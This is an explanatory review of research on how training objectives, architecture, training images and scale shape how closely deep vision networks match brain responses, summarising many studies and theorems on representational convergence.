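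The researchers attribute the convergence to variation in the images that the networks aren't trained to report. A network trained to name objects is shown chairs at many angles and positions, so it needs features that can handle changes in pose. A network trained to estimate pose is shown many kinds of object, and it can't work out how a chair is turned without representing something of the chair's shape. Each network thus learns part of what the other's task requires. The researchers present evidence that this variation causes some, but not all, of the convergence.

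If this explanation is right, the training task should affect a network's representations more clearly when the training images vary less. The similarity of the early and middle layers is also compatible with the map by Dwivedi and colleagues, which uses each encoder's last two layers.

### Telling images apart without labels

A network can also be trained without object labels. Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *A self-supervised domain-general learning framework for human ventral stream representation*, trained a network to treat each photograph as its own category. The network received five cropped, rescaled and recoloured copies of each photograph and turned each copy into 128 numbers. Training moved these five sets of numbers closer to their average and further from those of the 4,096 images the network had processed most recently.

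The network learned to group images by category even though it was trained without category labels. Konkle and Alvarez assigned each image one of the thousand ImageNet categories by a vote among its 200 nearest neighbours in the network's feature space. The vote was right 37.3% of the time, compared with 3.5% for an untrained network of the same design and 58.8% for a matched network trained on the category labels. Images of the same kind of thing look alike, so a network that spreads images out by appearance also tends to group them by kind.

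The brain data came from two fMRI experiments, one with eight objects at five orientations each and the other with 72 everyday inanimate objects. Konkle and Alvarez fitted an encoding model for each voxel, used the models to predict the response patterns for new images, and compared the distances between predicted patterns with the distances between measured ones. The method combines ridge regression's reweighting of features with RSA's comparison of distances. The table shows how much of the explainable variance each kind of network accounted for.

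| Images | Region | Trained without labels | Trained on categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects at several orientations | Early visual areas | 88% | 82% |
| | Back of the object-responsive cortex | 84% | 91% |
| | Front of the object-responsive cortex | 94% | 87% |
| Inanimate objects | Early visual areas | 74% | 65% |
| | Back of the object-responsive cortex | 47% | 41% |
| | Front of the object-responsive cortex | 32% | 28% |

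In 56 of 60 comparisons, the network trained without labels matched the brain better than the category-trained networks or did not differ significantly from them. After correction for the number of tests, the category-trained networks never matched the brain significantly better.

Untrained networks were competitive in the early areas and partly so at the back of the object-responsive cortex, so ties between the trained networks there may owe more to the architecture than to what the networks learned. Both kinds of trained network clearly beat the untrained one only at the front. The two scored 94% and 87% there on the first set of images, which strongly supports the view. On the inanimate objects they scored 32% and 28%, which leaves about two thirds of what there is to explain unexplained by either network. An objective that neither was trained on might explain some of it.

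Konkle and Alvarez also found that newer self-supervised networks, which classify objects more accurately, were no more brain-like. They use their own network to show that a brain-like representation of objects can develop without training on categories, but they don't claim that the brain learns by their method.

### One objective for the whole visual system

Tang, Gokce and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Perceptual Representations Across Visual Pathways Emerge from A Single Objective*, extend the argument from the ventral stream to the entire visual system. They compared families of networks with hours of recordings of people's brain responses and behaviour, and argue that one objective, modelling how the world changes over time, accounts for areas in both the ventral and dorsal streams.

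Tang (2025) describes the work's main comparison in a series of posts. The researchers used video networks with different training objectives to predict fMRI responses to natural films in about 10,000 voxels. Networks that process change over time did better than networks for still images in both dorsal and ventral areas. The best match was V-JEPA, a network from Meta that learns by predicting the features of hidden parts of a video.

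Tang and colleagues then considered ten tasks, including judging poses, social cues and actions, and found that two were enough to account for the match. One was recognising objects, and the other was recognising motion without help from appearance, as when moving dots alone show that someone is walking. Both abilities emerged from training on the single predictive objective. In the brain, the corresponding representations blended smoothly across the cortex and did not fall into separate streams.

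Several other studies point the same way:

- Bai, O'Connell and colleagues, in *Modeling shape-from-motion processing in the primate dorsoventral visual pathways*, studied how primates see an object's shape from its movement. Video networks trained to predict missing features matched both ventral and dorsal responses best.
- Al Karkari (2025) found that features from video networks predicted many brain regions better than features from image networks, using recordings of people watching films and people viewing still photographs.
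- Finzi, Margalit and colleagues, in *A single computational objective drives specialization of streams in visual cortex*, trained some networks on a task suited to each stream and found that they captured brain responses poorly. A network with one self-supervised objective, and an added constraint that neighbouring units respond alike, did better.

These results weaken the case for inferring an area's function from the task that best predicts its responses. If a single objective can produce features that match the whole visual system, areas can differ without each having its own objective. The dorsal stream might match networks trained on 3D tasks best only because it holds the part of a general representation that is most useful for those tasks.

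However, these results suggest that the choice of objective matters. In the study by Finzi and colleagues, the networks trained for particular streams did worse than the general network, and according to Tang, the ranking of video networks depended on how they were trained. Both studies support one broad objective over several narrow ones.

The objective alone also doesn't seem to produce the division into streams. *The functional specialization of visual cortex emerges from training parallel pathways*, an earlier study of mouse visual cortex, modelled both the ventral and the dorsal pathway with one predictive objective, but its network had two parallel pathways built in. Finzi and colleagues needed their constraint on neighbouring units to get separate streams.

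Standard vision networks also match the ventral stream better than the dorsal stream or the lateral stream, a third route along the side of the brain. Marvi and colleagues (2025) found this in *Sparse Components Distinguish Visual Pathways & Their Alignment to Neural Networks*, using a measure designed to be sensitive to what the individual components of a representation respond to. Their result fits with Tang's finding that still-image networks do worse than video networks. Together, the two findings suggest that the convergence is strongest among networks trained on photographs and in the ventral stream.

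### Dimensions that many networks share

The studies above compare whole networks. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, looked within networks to find which parts of their representations different networks share. They applied principal components analysis to each layer's activity, replacing the layer's features with uncorrelated dimensions ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then computed two numbers for each dimension.

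The first is universality. Chen and Bonner used ridge regression to predict dimension $d$ of one network from the activity of each of the $m$ other networks in turn, and took the median of the resulting correlations:

$$\text{universality}_d = \text{median}(r_{d,1}, r_{d,2}, \ldots, r_{d,m}).$$

If four other networks predict a dimension with correlations of 0.9, 0.85, 0.8 and 0.75, and a fifth with a correlation of 0.1, the universality is the median, 0.8, so a single odd network hardly affects it. Brain similarity is computed the same way, but with a person's fMRI responses in place of another network, and is averaged over the eight participants of the Natural Scenes Dataset. The regression therefore works as a decoder, predicting the network from the brain.

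The most relevant comparison covers nine ResNet-50s trained either to classify objects or on self-supervised tasks such as telling images apart, judging how far a picture has been rotated, and solving jigsaw puzzles made from pictures. Most of the networks' 43,132 dimensions were specific to one network, and the brain data did not predict them. A small set scored high on both universality and brain similarity. Across all dimensions, the two measures had a rank correlation of 0.68.

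Chen and Bonner found few brain-like dimensions that were unique to one network. Such dimensions should be common if training on a particular task gave a network its own resemblance to the brain. The researchers found much the same pattern across 19 networks with different architectures and across 20 copies of one network that started from different random weights.

The correlation could have two simpler explanations. First, shared dimensions tend to be those along which images vary most, and any large signal is easier to predict. Correcting for a dimension's rank by variance lowered the correlation for the varied tasks from 0.68 to 0.32, which was still significant. Second, natural images might produce shared dimensions in any network. Twenty untrained networks did share dimensions with one another, but these resembled the brain much less than the shared dimensions of trained networks did.

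The shared dimensions also carry semantic information. Chen and Bonner used RSA to compare the 100 most universal dimensions from the second-to-last layer of the nine networks with a language model's features for the images' captions. The correlation was 0.37, compared with 0.00 for the 100 least universal dimensions and 0.05 for the shared dimensions of untrained networks.

In a further test, they reduced each network to its ten or even its five most universal dimensions and repeated an ordinary RSA against visual cortex. The scores did not drop, and they rose slightly for the trained networks. RSA gives most weight to the dimensions along which images vary most, and the universal dimensions are usually among those, so this result is less surprising than it looks. It explains why networks tend to get similar RSA scores even when their other dimensions have little in common.

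Two aspects of Chen and Bonner's design favour convergence. Before the analysis, they kept only each feature's maximum over the whole image, which discarded all information about where the feature occurred. An edge map or a depth map differs from a list of a scene's contents in exactly this spatial information, so the procedure removes much of what Taskonomy's tasks would be expected to change. The set of tasks is also narrow. All nine networks learned something about whole images from a shared set of pictures, and none learned to estimate depth or surface direction.

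Chen and Bonner note that universality depends on the set of networks compared. If researchers trained a group of networks to count red pixels, the count would be universal among them but useless for modelling the brain. Many dimensions were also partly shared and partly brain-like, and networks in the same set still differed considerably in their RSA scores. Chen and Bonner therefore don't advise researchers to stop looking for better objectives.

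### A search across 162 vision models

A year later, a group that included Bonner repeated the search with many more networks and a different method. Mahner, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, passed 22,248 photographs of objects through 162 vision models and measured how similar each model's second-to-last layer made every pair of photographs. They then looked for a small set of dimensions that could account for each table of similarities $S$, by finding a table $W$ with no negative numbers such that

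$$S \approx WW^\top .$$

Each column of $W$ is one dimension, and its entries show how strongly each photograph belongs to it. One dimension might have high values for animals and another for red things. The researchers extracted 50 dimensions per model, 8,100 in all, and matched dimensions one to one between every pair of models. A dimension's universality is its average agreement with its matches in the other models, corrected for chance agreement.

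Universality scores ranged from almost zero to 0.54, while separate runs of the procedure on a single model agreed at about 0.84. So even the most universal dimensions are only partly the same across models. When people labeled a sample of the dimensions, they found no clear pattern in 78% of the least universal ones. They found semantic content, alone or combined with visual content, in 80% of the most universal ones.

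Mahner and colleagues then compared groups of models that differ in one respect.

| What varied | Models compared | Effect on universality |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | 64 models trained to classify ImageNet | Not significant |
| Number of training images | 12 models, half trained on a much larger version of ImageNet | None found |
| Self-supervised method | 10 ResNet-50s | Higher for methods that tell images apart, but not significant after correction |
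| Training with captions | 9 models from the SLIP family | Lower with captions alone, but not significant |
| Taskonomy task | 23 ResNet-50s | Large and significant |

They conclude that no single design choice accounts for universality. The last row is hard to reconcile with a strong version of that claim. The Taskonomy networks are the only group in the table with widely differing tasks, and the type of task accounted for about 60% of the variation between them. Semantic tasks gave the most universal dimensions, followed by 3D, geometric and 2D tasks. Among individual tasks, object classification ranked highest and denoising lowest. The non-significant results are weak evidence of no effect, because some groups were so small that even a large difference could fail the test. For example, the gap between the two kinds of self-supervised method was 1.76 standard deviations but was not significant.

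The Taskonomy networks had low universality, with group averages between 0.05 and 0.12, compared with a median of 0.22 for all 162 models. Mahner and colleagues attribute this to the narrow training tasks. The training images may also contribute, since these networks learned only from pictures of rooms and the test photographs show single objects. Most of the evidence for task-specific brain areas comes from these networks, whose representations have converged least.

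Models with more universal dimensions also better predicted recordings from macaque IT (r = 0.74) and which of three objects people would pick as the odd one out (r = 0.76). Within each model, the more universal half of the dimensions predicted people's choices with an accuracy of 0.42, compared with 0.37 for the other half and 0.33 for guessing. The difference between the halves is reliable but modest, and the less universal half still predicts choices slightly better than guessing.

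Mahner and colleagues found that universal dimensions were no more important than model-specific ones for reconstructing a model's own table of similarities (the typical correlation was 0.08). This appears to conflict with Chen and Bonner's finding that a handful of universal dimensions was enough to preserve a network's RSA score. The two results are compatible if the model-specific dimensions shape a network's geometry in ways that have no counterpart in the brain. But the studies also define dimensions differently, and Mahner and colleagues looked at only one late layer.

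### Why hard tasks might leave few solutions

These experiments don't explain why networks should converge. One proposed reason is the contravariance principle, which holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so any two solutions to a hard task are likely to be similar. For example, countless different networks can judge whether a picture is bright or dark, but nearly all of them would fail to name a thousand kinds of object from any angle and in any light.

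Cao and Yamins put the principle forward in 2024 as an informal argument. Yamins and Nayebi (2026), in *Contravariance Theory*, turned a version of it into theorems about networks whose layers each take a linear step and then a nonlinear one:

$$z_\ell = W_\ell h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell, \qquad h_\ell = \varphi(z_\ell).$$

Here $h_{\ell-1}$ is the output of the previous layer, $W_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ are learned numbers, and $\varphi$ acts on each unit separately. A common choice is $\varphi(t) = \max(t, 0)$, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

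They distinguish two ways in which networks A and B can agree at a layer. In *weak* alignment, a single linear map plus a constant turns A's activity into B's for every input. This is close to what a linear encoding model fits. In *strong* alignment, each unit in A has its own partner in B with the same response, up to a scaling factor. Weak alignment seems much easier to achieve. For example, if A's two units have values $a_1$ and $a_2$ and B's have values $a_1 + a_2$ and $a_1 - a_2$, the networks are weakly aligned, but no unit in A matches a unit in B.

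The difference disappears if the networks are also weakly aligned at the next layer. After the nonlinear step, A's output bends where its units switch off, at $a_1 = 0$ and $a_2 = 0$. B's output bends where $a_1 + a_2 = 0$ and where $a_1 - a_2 = 0$. No linear map can move a bend, so these two networks can't be weakly aligned at the next layer. To be aligned at both layers, B's units must switch off where A's do, so the units must match.

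This argument works only for units that matter. Yamins and Nayebi call a unit *used* if the inputs drive it across its switching point and the next layer reads its output. They measure how hard a task is for a layer by $m_\ell(\varepsilon)$, the smallest number of used units with which any network of the given architecture can bring its error down to $\varepsilon$. If A has $d_\ell^A$ units in that layer and solves the task to that level, and the networks are weakly aligned at layers $\ell$ and $\ell+1$, then

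$$\text{share of A's units with a partner in B} \;\ge\; \frac{m_\ell(\varepsilon)}{d_\ell^A}.$$

By the weak–strong equivalence theorem, if a task needs at least 384 of a layer's 512 units, at least 75% of the units are guaranteed to match. If it needs only 50, the guarantee falls to just under 10%. A task is therefore "hard" if it needs most of the layer, so the same task can be hard for a narrow network and easy for a wide one. A second version covers networks that are only approximately aligned, and its guarantee weakens as the errors grow.

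### From the last layer back to the first

The equivalence theorem assumes that networks already agree at two neighbouring layers. To explain why separately trained networks would agree, Yamins and Nayebi prove that agreement at the last layer spreads backwards, which they call zippering. Zippering requires the networks to be *minimal*, meaning that the units in each layer compute functions that can be told apart, with no redundant copies or units that cancel one another.

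Suppose two networks compute the same output at some layer. In each network, that output is a weighted sum of the nonlinear functions computed by the units in the previous layer. If two such sums are equal and neither contains redundant terms, their terms must almost always be the same, so the units in the previous layer match. The same reasoning applies to each earlier layer, back to the input. The exceptions occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights.

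Real networks never agree perfectly, so a further theorem covers small disagreements. Let $e_s$ be the mismatch at the last layer $s$, let $L_\ell$ be the most by which an error can grow in passing back from layer $\ell+1$ to layer $\ell$, and let $\theta$ be how exactly units must agree to count as matched, with 1 meaning perfectly. Then, for small enough $e_s$, the share of units that fail to match at an earlier layer $r$ with $d_r$ units is at most

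$$\frac{1}{d_r}\left(\frac{e_s\, L_r L_{r+1}\cdots L_{s-1}}{1-\theta}\right)^2 .$$

The product of the error-growth factors determines how far back the guarantee reaches. For example, with layers of 1,000 units, $\theta = 0.9$, a squared mismatch of 0.01, and errors that can double with each step back, at most 0.4% of units can fail to match one layer back and at most 26% four layers back. Five layers back, the bound exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. If errors didn't grow, the bound would be 0.1% at any depth. Yamins and Nayebi have not calculated the constants for any real architecture, so it isn't known which case is closer to real networks.

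### Whether real networks meet the conditions

Yamins and Nayebi conclude that convergence between artificial networks and brains is probably inevitable for minimal solutions to hard enough tasks. They leave open whether real networks are minimal and real tasks hard enough. They expect the ratio $m_\ell/d_\ell$ to be moderate or high because a network can have far more weights than it needs and still use most of the units in each layer, and because language models keep improving as they get larger, which suggests that the added units are useful. Both reasons are plausible, but neither is a measurement of the ratio. Yamins and Nayebi propose measuring it by removing units, or by retraining networks with narrower layers, and seeing when performance drops.

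Chen and Bonner's set of 20 networks provides a rough test of the theory. The networks had the same architecture, training images and task, and differed only in their starting weights, so the theory should apply to them better than to any other group. Most of their 36,596 dimensions were peculiar to a single network, whereas in the ideal case a linear regression from one network would recover every dimension of another. These networks evidently contain much that their task doesn't determine.

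The check is not conclusive, because many of those dimensions vary little between images, and some may be left over from the random starting weights. It also matters where in a layer researchers measure. Yamins and Nayebi describe AlexNet-like networks, trained from different random starts, that are close to weak alignment before each nonlinear step and much further apart just after it. Comparing outputs after that step would therefore underestimate how well the networks agree. They also cite a study of recurrent networks in which harder tasks made the learned dynamics more alike across starting points, even as the weights became more different. This directly supports the principle, though in a different kind of network.

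Two more assumptions are untested. The first is that training does not steer networks towards the rare weights for which zippering fails, and Yamins and Nayebi see no reason to expect that it would. The second is that the brain is minimal. They speculate that evolution favours this because redundant activity uses energy.

A greater problem for this view is that the theorems concern two solutions to the *same* task. Zippering begins with agreement at the last layer, but an edge map and a scene label are not linear transformations of each other. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect an edge-detection network and a scene-classification network to converge. If anything, it suggests that easy tasks such as 2D edge detection leave a network's features largely undetermined, while harder tasks constrain them more. This fits Mahner and colleagues' finding that, among the Taskonomy networks,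 semantic tasks gave the most widely shared dimensions and 2D tasks the least. V4's preference for semantic tasks might likewise reflect their difficulty as well as their content.

For networks trained on different tasks, Yamins and Nayebi point to a separate idea, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Huh and colleagues proposed it in 2024 after finding that networks trained on pictures and networks trained on text have partly similar representations, which they suggest is because both reflect the same underlying world. Yamins and Nayebi consider it mostly empirical so far, and note that the similarity it guarantees is much lower than for networks that share a task.

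Their review of research on language models supports this distinction. Layers at the same relative depth tend to resemble each other across models, but the training objective and the fine-tuning task still matter substantially. Fine-tuning mostly changes the top layers, which is another reason to think the last-layer comparison by Oota and colleagues exaggerated the differences between their ten networks.

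## The view that architecture, training images and scale matter more

If networks trained on different tasks learn much the same features, something other than the task must explain why some predict brain responses better than others. Neuroscientists have looked to a network's architecture, its training images, and its scale, meaning how large it is and how much it was trained. Architecture matters mostly in networks with little or no training, and scale improves the match with neural responses only up to a point. Training images have the most consistent effect, but it is hard to separate from the effect of the training objective.

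### What architecture achieves without training

An untrained network's match with the brain can't come from a task or training images, so it shows what architecture can do alone. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, compared trained and untrained versions of nine convolutional networks with 8 to 201 layers. The trained versions had all learned to classify ImageNet pictures. The researchers used RSA to compare each network with fMRI responses from human IT, late in the ventral stream, in 24 people who viewed 62 pictures of faces, objects and places.

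Storrs and colleagues scored each network with its raw features and again after reweighting them, because basic RSA can give a low score to a network that has the right features in the wrong proportions, such as too many for colour. To reweight the features, they reduced each layer to the 100 dimensions along which it varied most across 3,020 other photographs, and computed a distance table for each dimension. They then fitted a weight for each table so that the weighted sum came as close as possible to the brain's distances. They fitted the weights on some people and pictures and tested them on others.

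The table gives the average share of the explainable variance in IT that the networks accounted for.

| | Raw features | Reweighted features |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Trained to classify objects | 0.19 | 0.48 |

The untrained networks reach almost two thirds of the trained networks' score with raw features, but less than half after reweighting, so architecture looks like the main factor only before reweighting. Storrs and colleagues conclude that learning to classify objects gives a network features that IT also represents, but not in the proportions found in the brain.

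Among the trained and reweighted networks, architecture made little difference. Deeper networks did not match IT better, and the networks differed from one another no more than individual people did. MobileNet, a small network designed for phones, scored lowest of the nine when untrained and unweighted, and highest when trained and reweighted. An untrained network's score is therefore a poor guide to its score after training.

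In V1, training and reweighting also improved the match. But the nine networks all learned the same task from nearly the same pictures, so the study can't show whether architecture matters more or less than the objective. Storrs and colleagues also drew each untrained layer's random weights from a distribution with the same mean and spread as the trained layer's weights, so the untrained networks still reflected some effects of training.

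Later researchers found untrained networks that did better. According to ScienceBlog's *Brain-Like AI Emerges Without Training Data in New Study*, Kazemian, Elmoznino and Bonner (2025) compared dozens of wide networks, which have many features in each layer, with recordings from monkeys and people. Convolutional networks that changed the dimensionality of their representations in particular ways came close to classic pretrained networks in predicting these recordings. Wang and Ponce (2025), in *Structure as an inductive bias for brain–model alignment*, a commentary on the study, agree that structure alone can help explain the match. Width may account for some of the success, since a regression on more random filters is more likely to find a useful combination.

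*Cognitive Neural Architecture Search Reveals Hierarchical Entailment* describes convolutional networks with random weights that scored higher on brain alignment than pretrained classifiers, both with regression and with RSA. However, an evolutionary search had selected the random-weight networks' architectures for how well they matched the brain, an advantage the pretrained classifiers did not have.

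### An untrained lead in V1 that depended on the analysis

One argument for the importance of architecture is that untrained networks can match V1 responses better than trained ones. In *Untrained CNNs Exceed Backpropagation in V1 Alignment at High Evaluation Resolution*, Leutenegger (2026) trained copies of a small network with three convolutional layers to classify 8,000 pictures of 32 × 32 pixels, using four learning rules. One was backpropagation, the standard way of working out how each weight should change, and the other three were rules that brains could more plausibly use. Leutenegger then used RSA to compare these networks and an untrained one with fMRI responses from three people who viewed 720 pictures of objects. In V1, the untrained network scored 0.053 and the network trained with backpropagation scored 0.022.

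The networks received the pictures at 224 × 224 pixels, seven times the width of the training pictures. In *Evaluation Resolution Confounds Learning-Rule Comparisons in Model–Brain RSA of Early Visual Cortex* (2026), Leutenegger repeated the test at six sizes. At 32 pixels, the untrained and trained networks scored almost the same (0.045 and 0.046). As the pictures got larger, the trained network's score fell by half while the untrained network's rose slightly. The untrained network still led when Leutenegger shrank the pictures to 32 pixels and enlarged them again, so finer detail in the larger pictures was not the cause.

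The untrained network matched V1 only as well as a single number for each picture, its average brightness, which scored 0.054.

Leutenegger (2026), in *Whether untrained networks beat trained ones at V1*, then traced the lead to a choice in preparing the data. Each voxel has a typical level of response across pictures, and these levels form a profile that all the response patterns share. If this profile stays in the data, the patterns for pictures that drive V1 strongly are similar to the profile and therefore to one another, while the patterns for pictures that drive it weakly are less similar to the profile. The distances that RSA compares then mostly reflect how strongly each picture drives V1, which depends largely on its contrast. The untrained network scored better because its distances depended more on overall response strength than the trained network's did.

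Subtracting the profile reduced the untrained network's lead from 0.030 to 0.005. Of 28 ways to run the RSA on these data, 5 clearly favoured the untrained network, 9 the trained one, and 14 neither. Leutenegger also tested the Natural Scenes Dataset. None of the 28 analyses favoured the untrained network under the dataset's standard normalisation, which removes the profile. The untrained network led in all eight people when the profile was left in.

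With ridge regression, the trained network predicted V1 responses better than the untrained one in both datasets. The ridge results also showed that these small networks explain little, since a simple description of each picture's brightness and contrast predicted V1 better than any of them did. The networks are too small to settle what training adds to V1 in general, but they no longer provide evidence that untrained networks predict V1 better.

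Further forward, in the object-responsive lateral occipital complex, the network trained with backpropagation did better than the untrained one at every picture size. The difference was only about 0.01, but it remained when Leutenegger standardised the networks' features.

### Architecture as a head start

Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf's study of more than 600 networks suggests why architecture seems important in some studies and not in others. Families of networks trained on few images differed widely in how well they matched brain responses. CORnet-S, a convolutional network with recurrent connections modelled on those in the brain, matched them well after very little training, while vision transformers did worse. The gaps shrank with more training, and some transformers overtook CORnet-S.

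A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so a feature it learns in one corner works in all the others. A vision transformer is less constrained and has to learn more of this from data. Architecture can thus replace some training, but its advantage shrinks as a network sees more images. Its effects are therefore easiest to see in untrained networks. Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, compared trained and untrained versions of seven vision networks with varied designs. Scores varied widely among the untrained networks and were higher and closer together among the trained ones.

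### How a controlled contrast works

To find out how much the architecture, the training images or the objective matters, researchers need networks that differ in only one of them. Downloadable networks usually differ in several. The SLIP networks allow a controlled comparison of objectives because they share an architecture and a set of training images. The scores in this table are invented.

| Network | Architecture | Training pictures | Objective | Score |
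|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's CLIP | Transformer | 400 million | Match pictures with captions | 0.40 |
| SLIP family, captions only | Transformer | 15 million | Match pictures with captions | 0.36 |
| SLIP family, pictures only | Transformer | The same 15 million | Tell pictures apart | 0.35 |
| ImageNet classifier | Convolutional | 1.2 million | Name the object | 0.33 |

The gap of 0.07 between CLIP and the ImageNet classifier may not be due to captions, because the two networks also differ in architecture and training pictures. The two SLIP networks differ only in their objective, and the gap between them is 0.01, so captions add little at this scale. CLIP and the caption-trained SLIP network share an objective, so the gap of 0.04 between them probably reflects the training pictures, provided that their architectures are similar enough. The gap between the picture-trained SLIP network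 and the ImageNet classifier can't be interpreted, because those networks differ in objective, architecture and training pictures.

A contrast of this kind measures the effect of one property while the others have particular values, and the effect may differ at other values. For example, a comparison of transformers and convolutional networks would find a large effect of architecture if they were trained on ten pictures per category, but a small effect if they were trained on the full set. The size of an effect also depends on how different the compared options are. Switching between two objectives that both reward telling pictures apart will probably have a smaller effect than switching from edge detection to scene classification.

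### Comparing 224 networks

Conwell, Prince and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale examination of inductive biases shaping high-level visual representation*, made controlled comparisons among 224 networks. With other factors held constant, convolutional networks and transformers predicted visual brain responses almost equally well. Networks trained on pictures alone also did almost as well as networks trained to match pictures with captions. Differences in the training images had the largest and most consistent effect.

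Conwell and colleagues also found that many networks predicted brain responses about equally well although their representations clearly differed, and suggested that the standard methods for linking networks to brains may be too flexible. But such flexibility could equally hide differences between networks trained on different images, and the effect of training images was still visible.

Three years earlier, the same group had reported that the training task had clear effects. *What Can 5.17 Billion Regression Fits Tell Us About Artificial Models* (Conwell, Prince and colleagues, 2021) compared 72 networks with fMRI responses in 16 visual regions. Networks trained to categorise images or by self-supervision generally predicted responses better than the others. Architecture again made very little difference, even for networks without any convolution.

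These results may conflict less than they seem to, because one study can find a large difference between good and poor objectives while another finds almost none between two good ones. The 2021 study covered a range of tasks, and the self-supervised networks were among the best. The near-tie in 2024 was between a self-supervised objective and CLIP's, which has nearly the same loss function.

How well a study controls for other differences between networks probably matters as well. Networks trained on different tasks often learn from different pictures, so an effect of the images can look like an effect of the task. Raugel and colleagues criticise earlier studies, including 2021 work by Conwell's group, for using pretrained networks that differed in objective, architecture and training data at the same time. This problem can be large, since an ImageNet classifier matched the V4 recordings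 better than the Taskonomy network trained on a similar task.

### Why training images matter

Gokce and Schrimpf (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, found that the kind of training image matters as well as the number. Adding images improved the match to the brain in much the same way for networks trained on either of two broad collections, ImageNet and EcoSet, whose 565 categories reflect the things people most often encounter. Networks trained on Places365, a collection of scenes, matched the brain less well than networks trained on the same number of more general images.

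Comparing label-trained networks across these image sets changes the task as well as the images, because the labels define the task. A network trained on Places365 learns to name scenes, while one trained on ImageNet learns to name objects. Some of the effect credited to training images could therefore come from the task.

Self-supervised training avoids this problem because it needs no labels. Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of a network with DINOv3's objective, each on 10 million images of a different kind: pictures of the ordinary human world (from the web, street views and ImageNet), satellite images, and microscope images of cells. The copies had the same architecture, number of weights (300 million) and number of training steps. The copy trained on pictures of the human world matched brain responses best.

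This is better evidence that training images matter than the comparison with Places365, since the objective stayed the same. However, the brain data came from people viewing photographs of everyday things, and a network trained on images of cells may predict those responses poorly simply because its features don't suit such photographs. To show that a network needs humanlike visual experience to resemble the brain, researchers would also have to measure people's brain responses to satellite or microscope images and see whether the ranking of the networks stays the same.

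### Scale and the plateau in neural alignment

To study scale, Gokce and Schrimpf trained more than 600 networks to classify pictures. They varied the number of training pictures, from one per category to the full set, and the size of the networks, for example by scaling one design from a sixteenth to four times its usual width. They then tested how well linear regressions on the networks' features predicted recordings from macaque V1, V2, V4 and IT. They also tested whether the networks confused the same objects as primates do, which they called behavioural alignment.

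They described the results with curves of the form

$$S = E - A\,C^{-\alpha},$$

where $S$ is the alignment score and $C$ the amount of computation used in training, in units of 10 trillion operations. As $C$ grows, the second term shrinks towards zero and the score approaches $E$, its upper limit. The fitted curves were $S = 0.48 - 0.55\,C^{-0.16}$ for the neural recordings and $S = 1 - 1.4\,C^{-0.06}$ for behaviour. The table shows what they predict.

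| Operations used in training | Match with neurons | Match with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{17}$ | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| $10^{19}$ | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| $10^{21}$ | 0.45 | 0.54 |

As networks are scaled up, their match with neurons levels off just below half of the best possible score, while their match with behaviour keeps rising. Gokce and Schrimpf conclude that scale alone may be enough for a model of how primates recognise objects but not for a model of the ventral stream. The prediction for behaviour is a long extrapolation, though, since a score of 0.9 would take about $10^{32}$ operations, far more than anyone has used to train a network. The behavioural test may also favour these networks because it measures object recognition, the task they were trained on.

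Adding training images improved alignment more than enlarging the network. Gokce and Schrimpf estimate that the best use of ten times as much computation is to train on about five times as many images and make the network only about twice as large. Scale improved alignment least in V1 and V2 and most in IT and behaviour, which fits the earlier finding that the training task makes little difference in V1.

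The recordings covered only 168 sites in IT and 88 in V4, so the plateau could have been specific to those recordings. In the later study, Gokce and colleagues tested the same networks on eight datasets, covering recordings from inside the monkey brain, human fMRI, MEG and electroencephalography (EEG, which records electrical activity from the scalp). Alignment plateaued in every dataset, at a lower level for EEG and MEG than for fMRI and the monkey recordings.

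Part of the limit may come from the amount of brain data. Gokce and colleagues found that fitting the regressions to more brain responses raised the scores more than anything else they tried, and that the scores kept rising as they added data. A plateau measured with a fixed amount of brain data may therefore underestimate how well a network's features could predict brain responses.

### Size, training length and image type in DINOv3

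Gokce and Schrimpf used networks trained on labelled images, whereas Raugel and colleagues studied scale using DINOv3, which learns by self-supervision. They compared networks of five sizes, from 21 million to 7 billion weights, all trained on 1.7 billion pictures of the human world. They also tested the largest network at many points during its training. The brain data were fMRI from the Natural Scenes Dataset and MEG from four people who viewed 22,500 pictures.

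Besides linear predictivity, they measured whether a network's layers follow the order of processing in the brain. They used fMRI to check whether later layers best predict areas further from V1, and MEG to check whether they best predict later moments in the response.

All three factors affected each of these measures, and the largest networks trained on pictures of the human world matched the brain best. Training raised the average correlation across voxels from 0.03 to 0.09, with a correlation of 0.45 in the best voxel. The network reached half of its final score after 2% of its training, but by then it had processed about 800 million pictures. That is more than six times as many as a network processes in 100 passes through ImageNet, the usual training length in Gokce and Schrimpf's study.

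Networks came to match V1 and V2 early in training and prefrontal areas much later. Regions farther from V1 tended to take longer to reach half their final score (correlation 0.91). Whatever its task, a briefly trained network may therefore look like a good model of early visual areas and a poor model of later ones.

Raugel and colleagues trained on satellite and cell images at only one network size, so their results can't show whether image type matters more or less for larger networks. Every DINOv3 network also had the same training objective, so the study can't show whether these factors matter more than the objective.

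### What remains for the objective

Broad training objectives seem to be nearly interchangeable when other factors are equal. Gokce and colleagues fitted their scaling curves to networks trained on labels, and the curves also predicted the brain-alignment scores of other networks well, including self-supervised ones and ones trained on captions. If a self-supervised objective had given its networks a large advantage, their scores would have been well above the curves.

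The Taskonomy networks, each trained on a narrow objective, differ greatly in how well they match V4 and in how much they share with other networks. Architecture, training images and scale can't explain those differences, although task difficulty might explain some of them.

An experiment on the prefrontal cortex, the area at the front of the brain that supports working memory, suggests that training a network on many tasks may matter more than training it on the same tasks people perform. *Zero-shot neural predictivity in human prefrontal cortex* (2025) describes a single network trained on millions of visual decision-making tasks. The researchers tested it on fMRI from people performing 12 tasks it had not been trained on. It predicted their brain activity better than networks trained directly on those tasks, and larger versions did better still.

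This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the best model of a brain area is a network trained on the task the person is doing. The training objective could still matter, because the large network's advantage may come from the variety of tasks it learned. Variety and scale are difficult to separate, because a network trained on millions of tasks also sees far more examples than one trained on a dozen.

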